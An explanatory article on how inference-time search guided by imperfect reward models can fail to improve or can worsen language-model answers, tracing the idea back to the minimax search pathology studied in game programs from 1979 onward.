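# When more search against an imperfect reward model makes AI outputs worse

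## Search at inference time and the scores that guide it

Inference-time search methods improve a language model's answers after training by using more computation on each question. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question usually give different answers. In a search, the language model acts as the generator and produces many answers or beginnings of answers. A scorer gives each one a number, and the method keeps those with the highest numbers. The gain can be large. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model searching with a scorer's guidance reached accuracy comparable to that of a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems.

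An output's true quality is how correct or useful it is to the user, but the search maximises a proxy score, which often comes from a second trained model with errors of its own. A larger search finds more good answers, but also more bad answers that happen to score well. Around 1980, game programmers found that looking further ahead could make a program choose worse moves. The problem returned in the 2020s, once researchers began using learned scorers to choose among language-model answers.

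Experimenters usually measure true quality with an answer key, which can also contain mistakes. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and estimated that fewer than 2 percent contain serious errors. One of those errors appears in the paper's opening illustration, in which Tina has 36 sodas and the people at her party drink 9, 8 and 5 of them. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the sodas they drank and leaves her with 11 instead of 14.

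Many current models also use extra computation to write one long chain of reasoning before answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this separately from methods that compare finished answers and methods that compare unfinished ones. Lengthening a single chain doesn't involve picking the highest-scoring of several candidates, so it is a separate subject.

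### One problem, three procedures

In another GSM8K problem, roughly paraphrased, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, 8 dozen is 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. The scores in the following walk-through are invented.

Best-of-N samples N complete solutions independently and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose three samples end in 6, 3 and 0.5, with scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.22. Best-of-3 returns 6, which is correct. A fourth sample reads just as smoothly but divides the 96 cookies by 12 and ends in 8. It scores 0.84, so best-of-4 returns the wrong answer. More search means more samples, which are compared only after all of them are complete. A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with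 the largest total, so a single overrated solution has less influence.

Step-level beam search applies the scorer earlier. In the version that Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe, the generator writes K candidates for the first step, the scorer rates them, and the best b survive. Each survivor then receives K/b different continuations, which brings the number back to K, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. With K = 4 and b = 2, the first round for Beth's cookies might look like this:

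| Candidate first step | Proxy score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.90 | yes |
| 4 × 2 = 8 cookies | 0.74 | yes |
| 2 dozen is 24 cookies | 0.71 | no |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies | 0.15 | no |

The search has kept a wrong step and dropped a correct one (24 × 4 is also 96), but it still has a correct path to the answer. If the scorer had ranked "8 cookies" first and the beam had kept only one candidate, the search would have dropped every correct path. Hariri and colleagues point out that no later computation can recover a pruned answer.

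More search here means more width, which can be added in two ways. Raising the beam width b keeps more partial answers at each step. Raising K while b stays fixed makes more candidates compete for the same number of places, which gives the generator more chances to find a good step and the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. Best-of-N is the limiting case in which the whole answer counts as one step; *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes it as beam search of depth 1 and width N.

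Unlike beam search, which never goes back to a candidate it has dropped, tree search with backtracking can return to an option it passed over. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a depth-first version that follows the highest-rated step first until it has a complete answer or the rating falls to a set threshold. If the rating falls that far, the search abandons the branch, returns to the previous step and tries the next option. In the Beth example, if "8 cookies" had ranked first, the next line would give each person half a cookie and receive a low rating, so the search would back up and take "8 dozen" instead.

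Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate method, keeps a running average Q of the results found beneath each option. It chooses the option with the largest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n), where N counts visits to the current point, n counts how often the search has taken that option, and c is a constant. The second term grows when the search passes over an option, so the search eventually returns to it.

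Searching a tree more can mean visiting more branches or looking further ahead before using a score to make a choice. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested a simple form of looking ahead called lookahead search. To rate a step, the generator writes up to k further steps, the scorer rates where they end, and the original step gets that rating. They count this as k + 1 times the compute of ordinary beam search.

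More search can also improve results. Yao and colleagues ran a breadth-first version of their method, in effect a beam search, on 100 puzzles where the goal is to write an equation equal to 24 using four given numbers. GPT-4 solved 45% of them when the search kept one partial answer per step, and 74% when it kept five.

### Where the scores come from

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or ranks candidates. Most verifiers for language models are reward models, which are trained networks that take a question and an answer and return a number.

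An outcome reward model is trained on labels based only on final answers. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on their training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. This labeling needs no human grader if there is an answer key, but a solution with faulty reasoning is still labeled right if it happens to reach the correct number.

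A process reward model rates every step of a solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a process model and an outcome model that both make a prediction after each step. The outcome model's training label at each step records whether the final answer was right, while the process model's label records whether the steps so far are correct. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. They scored a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so three steps at 0.9 each give 0.73, and each further doubtful step lowers the score. The beam-search baselines in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) instead use an accumulated step score, and Snell and colleagues got their best results from the prediction at the last step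 alone.

Human labels are expensive, so developers often replace them with rollouts. The generator finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes that step's label. Snell and colleagues used rollouts after finding that even best-of-N could easily exploit a process reward model trained on the human labels from Lightman's group. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while their own generator was a PaLM 2 model.

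Rollout labels and human labels measure slightly different things. A rollout label depends on the generator, which may recover from a wrong step if it is strong or fail after a correct one if it is weak. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that correctness is a property of the step itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews comparisons in which automatic step labels can still lag behind human annotations. Training on rollouts also makes the distinction between process and outcome reward models less clear, because a process reward model trained this way estimates the chance of eventual success, as an outcome-trained model does when it scores an unfinished answer.

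Exact checkers involve no learning. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if it follows from the rules of Lean's logic. A valid proof may still establish something other than the intended claim, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns. According to Lean's reference manual, the user must also trust the people who wrote any imported libraries. For computer programs, the usual checker is a suite of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and can miss faults that those inputs do not trigger. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider tree search most effective where the final answer can be checked reliably, as it often can in mathematics and programming.

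A check that is perfect on finished answers can still be a poor guide to unfinished ones. Lean can confirm that a proof step is valid even when, as *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) notes, the step doesn't help complete the proof. A calculator would likewise confirm "4 + 2 = 6" in the cookie problem. For pruning to be safe, Hariri and colleagues require a partial check to be sound, meaning that it rejects the beginning of an answer only when no continuation can be correct. Learned reward models generally don't guarantee this.

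### The evaluation function in game search

Game programs used this kind of scorer long before language models did. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some number of moves ahead and applies a heuristic evaluation function to the positions it reaches. The function gives each position a score, for example an advantage in fractions of a pawn, and the program picks the move that leads to the best score it can secure against good replies. The score is a proxy for true quality, which is whether the move helps to win the game.

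In single-player problems, such as finding a route, the heuristic estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that if this estimate never exceeds the true cost, the classical algorithm A* finds an optimal solution whenever one exists, even when the estimate is inaccurate.

A reward model scores a partial answer as an evaluation function scores a chess position. Yao and colleagues make this comparison, noting that people programmed the heuristic for the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo learned its heuristic, and their own method prompts a language model to supply one. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) rewrites the method in textbook notation, with each partial answer as a node that has a heuristic value. However, a language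 model solving a word problem has no opponent, so a result that depends on two players taking turns may not carry over. A learned reward model also has no counterpart to the condition that guarantees A* will find an optimal solution.

### Three meanings of "worse"

Researchers often compare search methods by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated candidate is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates coverage by drawing n samples per problem and counting the c correct ones. The chance that a random k of those samples include a correct one is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Coverage at k samples is the average of this chance over all problems. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, the chance is 20% for one draw and 53% for three.

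Coverage is the accuracy a perfect scorer would reach on the same candidates. When samples are independent, coverage can only rise as more are drawn, but accuracy after selection can fall. The coverage of a guided search can also fall, because pruning determines which answers are completed.

The claim that more search makes outputs worse can refer to three different findings, labeled (a), (b) and (c) from here on. The numbers in the tables are invented.

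**(a) True quality falls in absolute terms.** The returned answers score higher and higher, but past some point fewer of them are right.

| Samples per problem | Average proxy score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 51% |

Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of 6-billion-parameter models improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. An imperfect scorer does not have to cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true value. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so best-of-N picks the same answer as it would with the true values.

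**(b) True quality rises but falls behind unguided sampling.** More search keeps improving the output, but more slowly than sampling without a scorer does. Past some budget, unguided sampling gives better output for the same compute.

| Complete answers per problem | Coverage, guided search | Coverage, unguided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 52% |
| 16 | 68% | 70% |
| 64 | 72% | 83% |

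On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that beam search with a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of unguided sampling at one sample and about 5 points behind at 32. Such results depend on what counts as an equal budget. Yu's group counted only the b solutions that the beam completes, but in these runs the search wrote eight candidates at each step for every one it kept. At 32 samples, it therefore did worse than the baseline despite generating several times as much text. Snell and colleagues count all the candidates in the beam, and their unguided baseline still uses the scorer at the end to choose among finished answers. Because of these differences, the two papers' curves are not directly comparable.

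**(c) True quality levels off.** Extra samples stop helping but do no harm beyond their cost.

| Samples per problem | Coverage | Correct answers after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 66% | 38% |
| 100 | 86% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 41% |

Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama 3 model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of their selection methods, which included majority voting and reward models, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With an exact checker, accuracy would equal coverage.

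In some experiments, more search improves outputs. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a prompted language model scored partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, and beam search guided by those scores produced better answers with a larger search budget in every setting tested. However, one smaller model did worse on science questions with beam search than with a single direct answer, most clearly when the budget was small.

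## 1979 to 1982: deeper game search is found to give worse moves

### Minimax and the belief in depth

A chess program chooses a move by combining the scores of positions several moves ahead. The usual rule is minimax, which assumes that each player picks the continuation that scores best for them. In the invented example below, the program can make two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The scores are in pawns, from the program's side, with a knight worth 3 and a queen worth 9.

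| Program's move | Score right after the move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a knight | +3 | −6 (queen lost) | +3 | −6 |
| Quiet move | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

A program that looks one move ahead takes the knight, because +3 beats 0. A program that looks two moves ahead gives the capture the score of the opponent's lower-scoring reply, −6, so it plays the quiet move. In a deeper tree, a position's backed-up value is the highest of its successors' values if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. This procedure, called minimax, uses the evaluation function's estimates at the bottom of the tree as if they were exact.

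By the late 1970s, chess programs such as Belle, Chess 4.7 and Duchess had shown how much deeper search could help. In *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* (1979), Nau wrote that almost everyone agreed that deeper search gives better decisions, but he knew of no theoretical study of the question. Ken Thompson later measured the benefit in chess by playing versions of Belle with different search depths against each other, as Kaindl recounts in *Minimaxing* (1988). Each extra ply (one move by one player) added about 250 points to the program's Elo rating, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½.

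### Nau's theorem

Nau's thesis began with a suggestion from the computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran to investigate when searching one level deeper is better. The model covers games without draws, so every position is a forced win for one side. A decision matters only at a critical position, where the player to move has a forced win but could lose it by choosing the wrong move. In Nau's game trees, every critical position has m moves that keep the win and n that lose it.

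The evaluation function returns a whole number from 0 to some maximum r. A good one tends to give higher numbers to won positions. The function's errors are random and independent from one position to the next. The theorem is that, as search depth grows, the chance that minimax picks a winning move at a critical position tends to m/(m + n), the same as for a player who moves at random. This holds for almost every evaluation function of this kind and for all but finitely many choices of m and n. For finite games cut from these trees, it applies only while the search stops before the end of the game.

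The simplest tree has one good move and one bad move at each critical position, so a random player is right half the time. Nau calculated the chance of a correct move for several evaluators on this tree. The "fair" evaluator below gives a won position a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3 with chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. For a lost position, the chances are reversed. The "excellent" evaluator uses a scale from 0 to 4 and gives a won position the top score 80% of the time.

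| Search depth | Fair evaluator | Excellent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 59.3% | 98.3% |
| 6 | 53.5% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 50.2% | 77.9% |
| 12 | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 50.9% |

A better evaluator delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. A test of the excellent evaluator that stopped at depth 4 would show accuracy falling by barely one percentage point. On this tree, only a perfect evaluator, whose scores for won and lost positions never overlap, avoids the decline. Deeper search also erases misleading information. When Nau reversed the excellent evaluator's scores, it chose correctly 0.4% of the time at depth 1 and 42% at depth 2, approaching 50% as the search deepened.

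Other trees can avoid this decline in move quality if each critical position has several good moves. In these trees, the evaluator's granularity (the number of distinct values it can return) also matters. With a reasonably fine scale, Nau found that deeper search gave worse moves only in trees with many moves per position or few good moves for each bad one.

### Why sibling moves tie

The decline happens because deeper search more often gives competing moves the same backed-up value, as Nau explained in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), and the program must then choose between them at random. With the fair evaluator, the good move and the bad move tie 20% of the time at depth 1 and about 60% of the time at depth 9. At depth 9, the good move receives a value of 2 in 73% of cases and 1 in the other 27%, while the bad move receives 2 in 72% and 1 in 28%. Even when the two values differ, the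 higher one is only slightly more likely to belong to the good move.

A related result about who moves last gives an intuition for this. Suppose every position has two moves, and each final position has an independent probability x of being a win for the player who moves last. One level up, that player chooses between two final positions and needs only one to be a win, so the chance becomes 1 − (1 − x)². At the level above that, the opponent chooses, so both options must be wins for the last player, and the chance is squared. Repeating these two steps drives the chance towards 1 if x starts above about 0.382 and towards 0 if it starts below that. A starting chance of 50% becomes 56% after two levels and 98% after ten.

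The same arithmetic applies to scores if "a win" is replaced by "a score of at least 2", then "a score of at least 3", and so on. In a deep enough search, each of these chances is close to 0 or 1, so almost every position has the same backed-up value. Nau offered this only as an intuition, because the scores in the theorem's trees are not fully independent.

The surviving value makes every option look good at odd depths, where the searching player makes the last move in the searched tree, and bad at even depths, where the opponent does. Nau called this "manic-depressive" behavior and noted that programs for chess and checkers showed it too, although their play still improved with depth.

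### How errors grow from level to level

Nau's trees fix the number of good and bad moves at each critical position. In 1980 D. F. Beal published an analysis in which won and lost positions occur at random. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, gives the equations for a win/loss model of this kind and credits Beal with first observing the effect. But Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, dates the discovery to the 1979 thesis, and Kaindl describes Beal's findings as independent.

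Suppose that each position has two moves, and label every position as won or lost for the player about to move. A position is lost only if both moves give the opponent a won position. If a share k of the positions at one level is lost, the share one level up is therefore (1 − k)². The share stays constant from level to level when

k = (1 − k)², which gives k = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382.

This is the same number as the threshold in the last-player argument. About 38% of positions are lost and 62% are won.

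Now let the evaluator make mistakes. Call p the chance that it misreads a won position as lost, and q the chance that it misreads a lost position as won. Both successors of a lost position are won for the opponent. If the evaluator misreads either of them, the original position looks won. After one level of back-up, the chance of misreading a lost position is therefore

q′ = 1 − (1 − p)².

A won position has at least one successor that is lost for the opponent. Both are lost in k²/(1 − k), or 23.6%, of won positions, and exactly one is lost in the other 76.4%. The position looks lost only if every successor looks won to the opponent. When both successors are lost, this takes two misreadings, with probability q². When only one is, the evaluator must misread that one and read the other correctly, with probability q(1 − p). Together these give

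p′ = 0.236q² + 0.764q(1 − p).

The table starts with an evaluator that misclassifies 10% of positions of each kind. The last column covers positions with one right move and one wrong move. In these positions, the program always chooses the wrong move if it misclassifies both successors, and does so half the time if it misclassifies only one, so its probability of error is (p + q)/2.

| Levels of back-up | Lost positions misread (q) | Won positions misread (p) | All positions misread | Chance of a wrong move |
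|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

Back-up corrects some mistakes. After one level, the error on won positions falls from 10% to 7.1%, because a won position with two good moves is still rated as won if the evaluator gets one of them wrong. But the error on lost positions almost doubles, and at the next level that larger error carries over to the won positions.

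Errors still grow when the evaluator is more accurate. When p and q are small, q′ is about 2p and p′ is about 0.764q, so two levels multiply either error by roughly 2 × 0.764, or 1.53. A 1% error rate becomes about 1.5% after two levels. Luštrek notes that the chance of a wrong move reaches 50% in the limit.

The model assumes that the value of each position at the bottom of the tree is independent of its neighbors' values. It also relies on the players alternating, since a position is good for one player exactly when it is bad for the other.

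### Pearl's board-splitting game

Both models treat the evaluator's mistakes as random noise. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) tested a playable game with an ordinary evaluation function. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search procedures, not to show that deeper search could produce worse moves.

The game starts with a board of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other player does the same with a horizontal cut. They take turns until a single square is left. The player who moved last wins if it contains a 1 and loses if it contains a 0. A game of 12 moves needs a board of 64 by 64 squares. Nau gave each square a 38.2% chance of containing a 1, because with any other probability one player would have a forced win on almost every large board.

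The evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board. This is a sensible guide because a board with more 1s is more likely to be a forced win for the last player. It also becomes much more accurate as the game goes on. A player who compares the counts of the two halves chooses correctly 63.3% of the time with 12 moves left, 76.5% with 7 left and 94.7% with 3 left. A deeper search applies the count to positions nearer the end, where it is more accurate.

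Nau measured decisions only at positions where the choice matters because one move leads to a forced win and the other to a forced loss. A decision is correct if it picks the winning move. When both moves have the same backed-up value, the program picks at random, so it has a 50% chance of being correct.

The table gives the results with 12 moves left. It also includes a variant, the incremental game, in which neighboring positions have similar strength.

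| Search depth | Correct decisions, Pearl's game | Correct decisions, incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 92.0% |
| 5 | 60.7% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 60.2% | 94.1% |
| 7 | 59.9% | 95.8% |
| 8 | 58.5% | 96.5% |
| 9 | 59.5% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 98.0% |
| 11 or 12 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, each extra level of search up to depth 10 makes the decision worse, except for a slight improvement at depth 9. This is an absolute decline, which is finding (a) in the earlier list.

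Accuracy collapses at depth 10 because ties are most common there. The program is counting 1s on boards of four squares, so only five scores are possible. Such a board has a 49% chance of at least two 1s, which is above the 38.2% threshold, and a 16% chance of at least three, which is below it. Back-up pushes the first chance towards 1 and the second towards 0, so nearly every position gets a value of exactly 2. The two moves tie in about 97% of decisions. The program is right in the remaining 3% and in half of the ties, so it chooses correctly 51.7% of the time.

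When the program searches one level deeper, it is always right. The boards it scores have two squares, and the last player is about to choose between them. That player wins if either square contains a 1, so a count of zero means a loss and any other count means a win. The evaluation is exact from this depth on, so minimax has no errors to amplify.

Nau calculated exactly how often each search depth led to a correct decision in Pearl's game, then checked the results by simulating 3,200 random games of each length. The two sets of results agreed to within 4%. Deeper search still helped in short games. With 7 moves left, the share of correct decisions rose from 76.5% at depth 1 to 80.6% at depth 5. As games grew longer, deeper search more often reduced accuracy. With 15 moves left, the share fell from 58.8% at depth 1 to 50.1% at depth 13.

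### Games in which strength changes gradually

In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board are independent, so one can be a forced win and the other a forced loss regardless of earlier moves. In chess, a single move usually changes a position only a little, so a player who is a queen ahead is still ahead in most of the possible next positions.

Nau's incremental game imitates this. It has the same moves and evaluation function as Pearl's game, but the board is set up differently. Each move in the game tree gets a value of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a position's strength is the sum of the values along the path that leads to it. Positions that share most of their path therefore have similar strengths. A final square contains a 1 if its sum is positive and a 0 otherwise. In this game, accuracy rose with depth, from 87.2% at depth 1 to 98.0% at depth 10. Nau later replaced these figures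 with more accurate estimates of 91.3% and 98.8%.

The comparison is imperfect because the two games differ in the evaluator's accuracy as well as in how similar neighboring positions are. Even without look-ahead, counting 1s is a much better guide in the incremental game. Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the result, since Nau's theorem predicts a decline even for an evaluator that starts out right 99.6% of the time. Pearl's game also rules out one popular explanation for the success of deep search in chess, that evaluation functions become more reliable near the end of the game. The count of 1s becomes more reliable near the end of Pearl's game, and deeper search still made the decisions worse. Experts on chess programs also told Nau that chess evaluators don't become more reliable near the end.

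The 1983 simulations instead varied the number of moves available at each position. In Pearl's game with 7 moves left, increasing the search depth from 1 to 5 raised the share of correct decisions from 76.2% to 81.1% when each position had two available moves, but lowered it from 59.4% to 53.8% when each had five. In the incremental game with five available moves per position, the share rose from 96.9% to 99.8%.

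A more general theorem in the same paper suggests that independence is the cause. It covers evaluators whose chance of giving a position the top score depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions at the same depth. If each position has enough moves, the chance that all of them tie approaches 1 as the search deepens. Pearl's game meets this independence condition and the incremental game does not, although neither meets every condition of the theorem. Nau thought that deeper search does not worsen play in chess and checkers partly because strength changes gradually in those games. Other researchers soon proposed further explanations.

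## 1982 to 2022: why most real games escape the effect

### Similar neighbors

In 1982 Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, blamed the effect on the assumption that neighboring positions are independent, as Nau also did. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount this in *Search versus Knowledge*.

In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) point out that when each position has two moves, one level of search adds error only if both moves lose. With an evaluator that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of misjudging such a position rises to 19%, but it falls to 9% if one move wins and to 1% if both do. Any game that both players can win contains positions where every move loses, so Wilson and colleagues expect every interesting game to have places where looking further ahead is less reliable. But if the opponent has two winning replies to each of the losing moves,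 a second level of search reduces the 19% error to about 2%.

Similarity often gives a winning player more than one winning move. In the random win/loss model, only 23.6% of won positions had two winning moves, and small errors grew by a factor of 1.53 every two levels. If a share s of won positions has two winning moves, the same equations give a factor of about 2(1 − s), so small errors shrink once s exceeds one half. With s at 70%, they shrink by 40% every two levels.

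Judea Pearl agreed that strong similarity removes the decline but doubted that chess has enough of it. He pointed out that a player can deliberately ruin almost any chess position in a single move.

### Games that end early

Pearl's explanation was that real games are full of sudden endings, or traps. A program that reaches a checkmate doesn't have to estimate who is winning, so the positions just before it get more reliable values, and a deeper search finds more such positions. According to *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985), Pearl had shown that without such endings, an evaluator would need to become over 50% more accurate with each level of search to prevent the decline.

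Abramson tested the idea on Pearl's board-splitting game, in which all games have the same length but some boards are certain wins well before the last move. If a board has a complete row of 1s, the player who cuts horizontally can always keep that row, and the opponent's vertical cuts only shorten it. A complete column of 0s guarantees a win for the other player in the same way. Abramson's evaluator gives an extreme score to these boards and to boards with a main diagonal of 1s, and otherwise counts the 1s as before.

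In each game, one player looked only at the next moves while the other searched deeper. Abramson ran 100 random games for each search depth. With the plain count, deeper search reduced wins once the game was long enough and offered enough moves. With the new evaluator, wins did not decline in any of the settings where the plain count had failed. The new evaluator also helped in a smaller game where deeper search had not reduced wins. The horizontal player, searching to level 10 of a 12-level game, won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the new evaluator. Part of that gap may exist because the new evaluator is biased toward recognizing the horizontal player's winning patterns.

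These results support a broader version of Pearl's idea. No game in Abramson's experiment ended early, so the benefit came from being certain about some positions partway through the game.

Sadikov and colleagues then examined a chess endgame in which neighboring positions are similar and traps are common. White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and White can lose the rook within two moves through careless play. A database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate for each of 28,056 positions. The researchers added random errors to these numbers and searched up to 32 plies ahead. The backed-up values were mostly no more accurate than the noisy scores, and some were less accurate. Yet White played better with deeper search, up to a point, as long as the errors had a standard deviation below three moves.

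The two findings are compatible because most of the error was a bias that all the options shared. White chooses the move with the lowest estimated number of moves to checkmate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, which makes the chosen move look better than it is. This overestimation from selection shifted White's options by similar amounts, so their order stayed mostly intact. When Sadikov and colleagues corrected for the bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth. Wilson and colleagues therefore judge a search by how often it picks a correct move rather than by how accurate its values are.

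### Errors that shrink with depth

Deeper search can also help without similarity or traps. In *Why Minimax Works* (2005), Luštrek, Gams and Bratko kept the structure of Beal's model but gave positions real-number values instead of "won" and "lost". The evaluator's errors followed a Gaussian bell curve with the same spread at every depth. Neighboring values were still independent, but deeper search no longer made results worse.

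If 0 is the border between losing and winning, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the evaluator puts a position with a true value of 0.5 on the wrong side 31% of the time, and a position with a true value of 3 about 0.1% of the time. Minimax draws values towards the middle, so in an undecided game the positions near the top of the tree lie close to the border, while those further down are more spread out. A deeper search therefore applies the evaluator to more clear cases, and the chance of mistaking a win for a loss falls with depth even though the noise is equally large everywhere. In the model, this chance falls fast enough to outweigh the growth of errors during back-up.

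Beal had set the chance of such a mistake to be the same at every depth. Luštrek (2007) considers this assumption unrealistic and the reason deeper search gives worse results in win/loss models, in a doctoral thesis on search pathology, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*.

Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* also explains how taking a maximum can reduce error. Suppose a player chooses between two positions, and the better one has a true value of 5. If its score is too low, at 4, the weaker position may score 4.6, which moves the maximum back towards 5. If the better position's score is too high, the weaker one usually scores lower and doesn't affect the maximum. The weaker position increases the error if its own score is well above 5, but this is less likely because its true value is lower.

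The size of the benefit depends on how far apart the true values are. The table shows a direct calculation for two scores with independent Gaussian errors. All numbers are in units of the standard deviation of one score's error, and "typical error" is the root mean square.

| Gap between the two true values | Upward bias of the maximum | Typical error of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
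| 1 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the two positions are equally good, the maximum is less scattered than a single score but biased upward, so its typical error is the same. If one position is better by about one standard deviation, the typical error falls by a tenth. A very large gap leaves the error almost unchanged, because the weaker position almost never has the higher score. With more options, the bias can outweigh the reduction in scatter. The maximum of ten equally good positions is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, and its typical error is 1.65 standard deviations. In the rook endgame, taking the minimum at the next level did not cancel this bias.

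### Few scores and many moves

The decline returns in Luštrek's model if the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. Back-up eliminates the highest and lowest values first. In the example below, each position has two moves, the scores at the bottom of the tree are independent, and the player who moves last wants a high score. At the bottom, 38.2% of positions score at least 2, the share that keeps the game undecided.

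| Levels of back-up | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 36.8% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 49.7% | 30.5% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 61.6% | 38.0% | 0.2% |

After six levels, almost every position has a value of 1 or 2, and the tree behaves like the win/loss model in which errors grow. This collapse takes longer when the scale is finer or neighboring positions have similar values. It happens faster when each position has more moves, because each back-up keeps one value and discards the rest.

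In *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007), Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues measured how fine the scoring scale must be. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 trees with independent values and compared the share of wrong moves at search depths 1 and 5. The table gives the number of distinct scores at which the deeper search stopped being worse.

| Moves per position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
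|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct scores needed | 11 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 30 | 39 | 58 | 85 |

A follow-up to the 2005 paper, *Is real-valued minimax pathological?* (2006), suggested that chess may escape the decline because most chess programs use thousands of distinct scores. That many scores might not be enough unless neighboring positions have similar values. If the values are independent, the number of scores needed grows exponentially with the number of available moves, which in chess is often 30 or more. Similarity keeps the number of scores needed fairly low, but it doesn't always prevent the decline. In one of the constructions that Kaluža and colleagues tried, trees with many moves per position still showed a decline at the highest level of similarity.

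Researchers did not always agree that granularity matters. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that Bratko and Gams, and also Pearl, concluded in the 1980s that finer scales do not prevent the decline. In 1998, Scheucher and Kaindl found the opposite in simulations, where multivalued scores sharply reduced the errors of deeper searches.

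### Chess endgames, kalah and the 8-puzzle

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues varied branching, granularity and similarity in simulated game trees, then looked for the same patterns in real games. In the simulations, deeper search was more likely to hurt, and hurt more, when positions had many possible moves, there were few distinct scores, and neighboring positions were dissimilar.

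The real games were two chess endgames, the 8-puzzle and kalah. Zuckerman and colleagues report that deeper search helped overall in the chess endgames but gave worse decisions in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. They report a share of 19.7% for the 8-puzzle, a one-player game of sliding numbered tiles into order.

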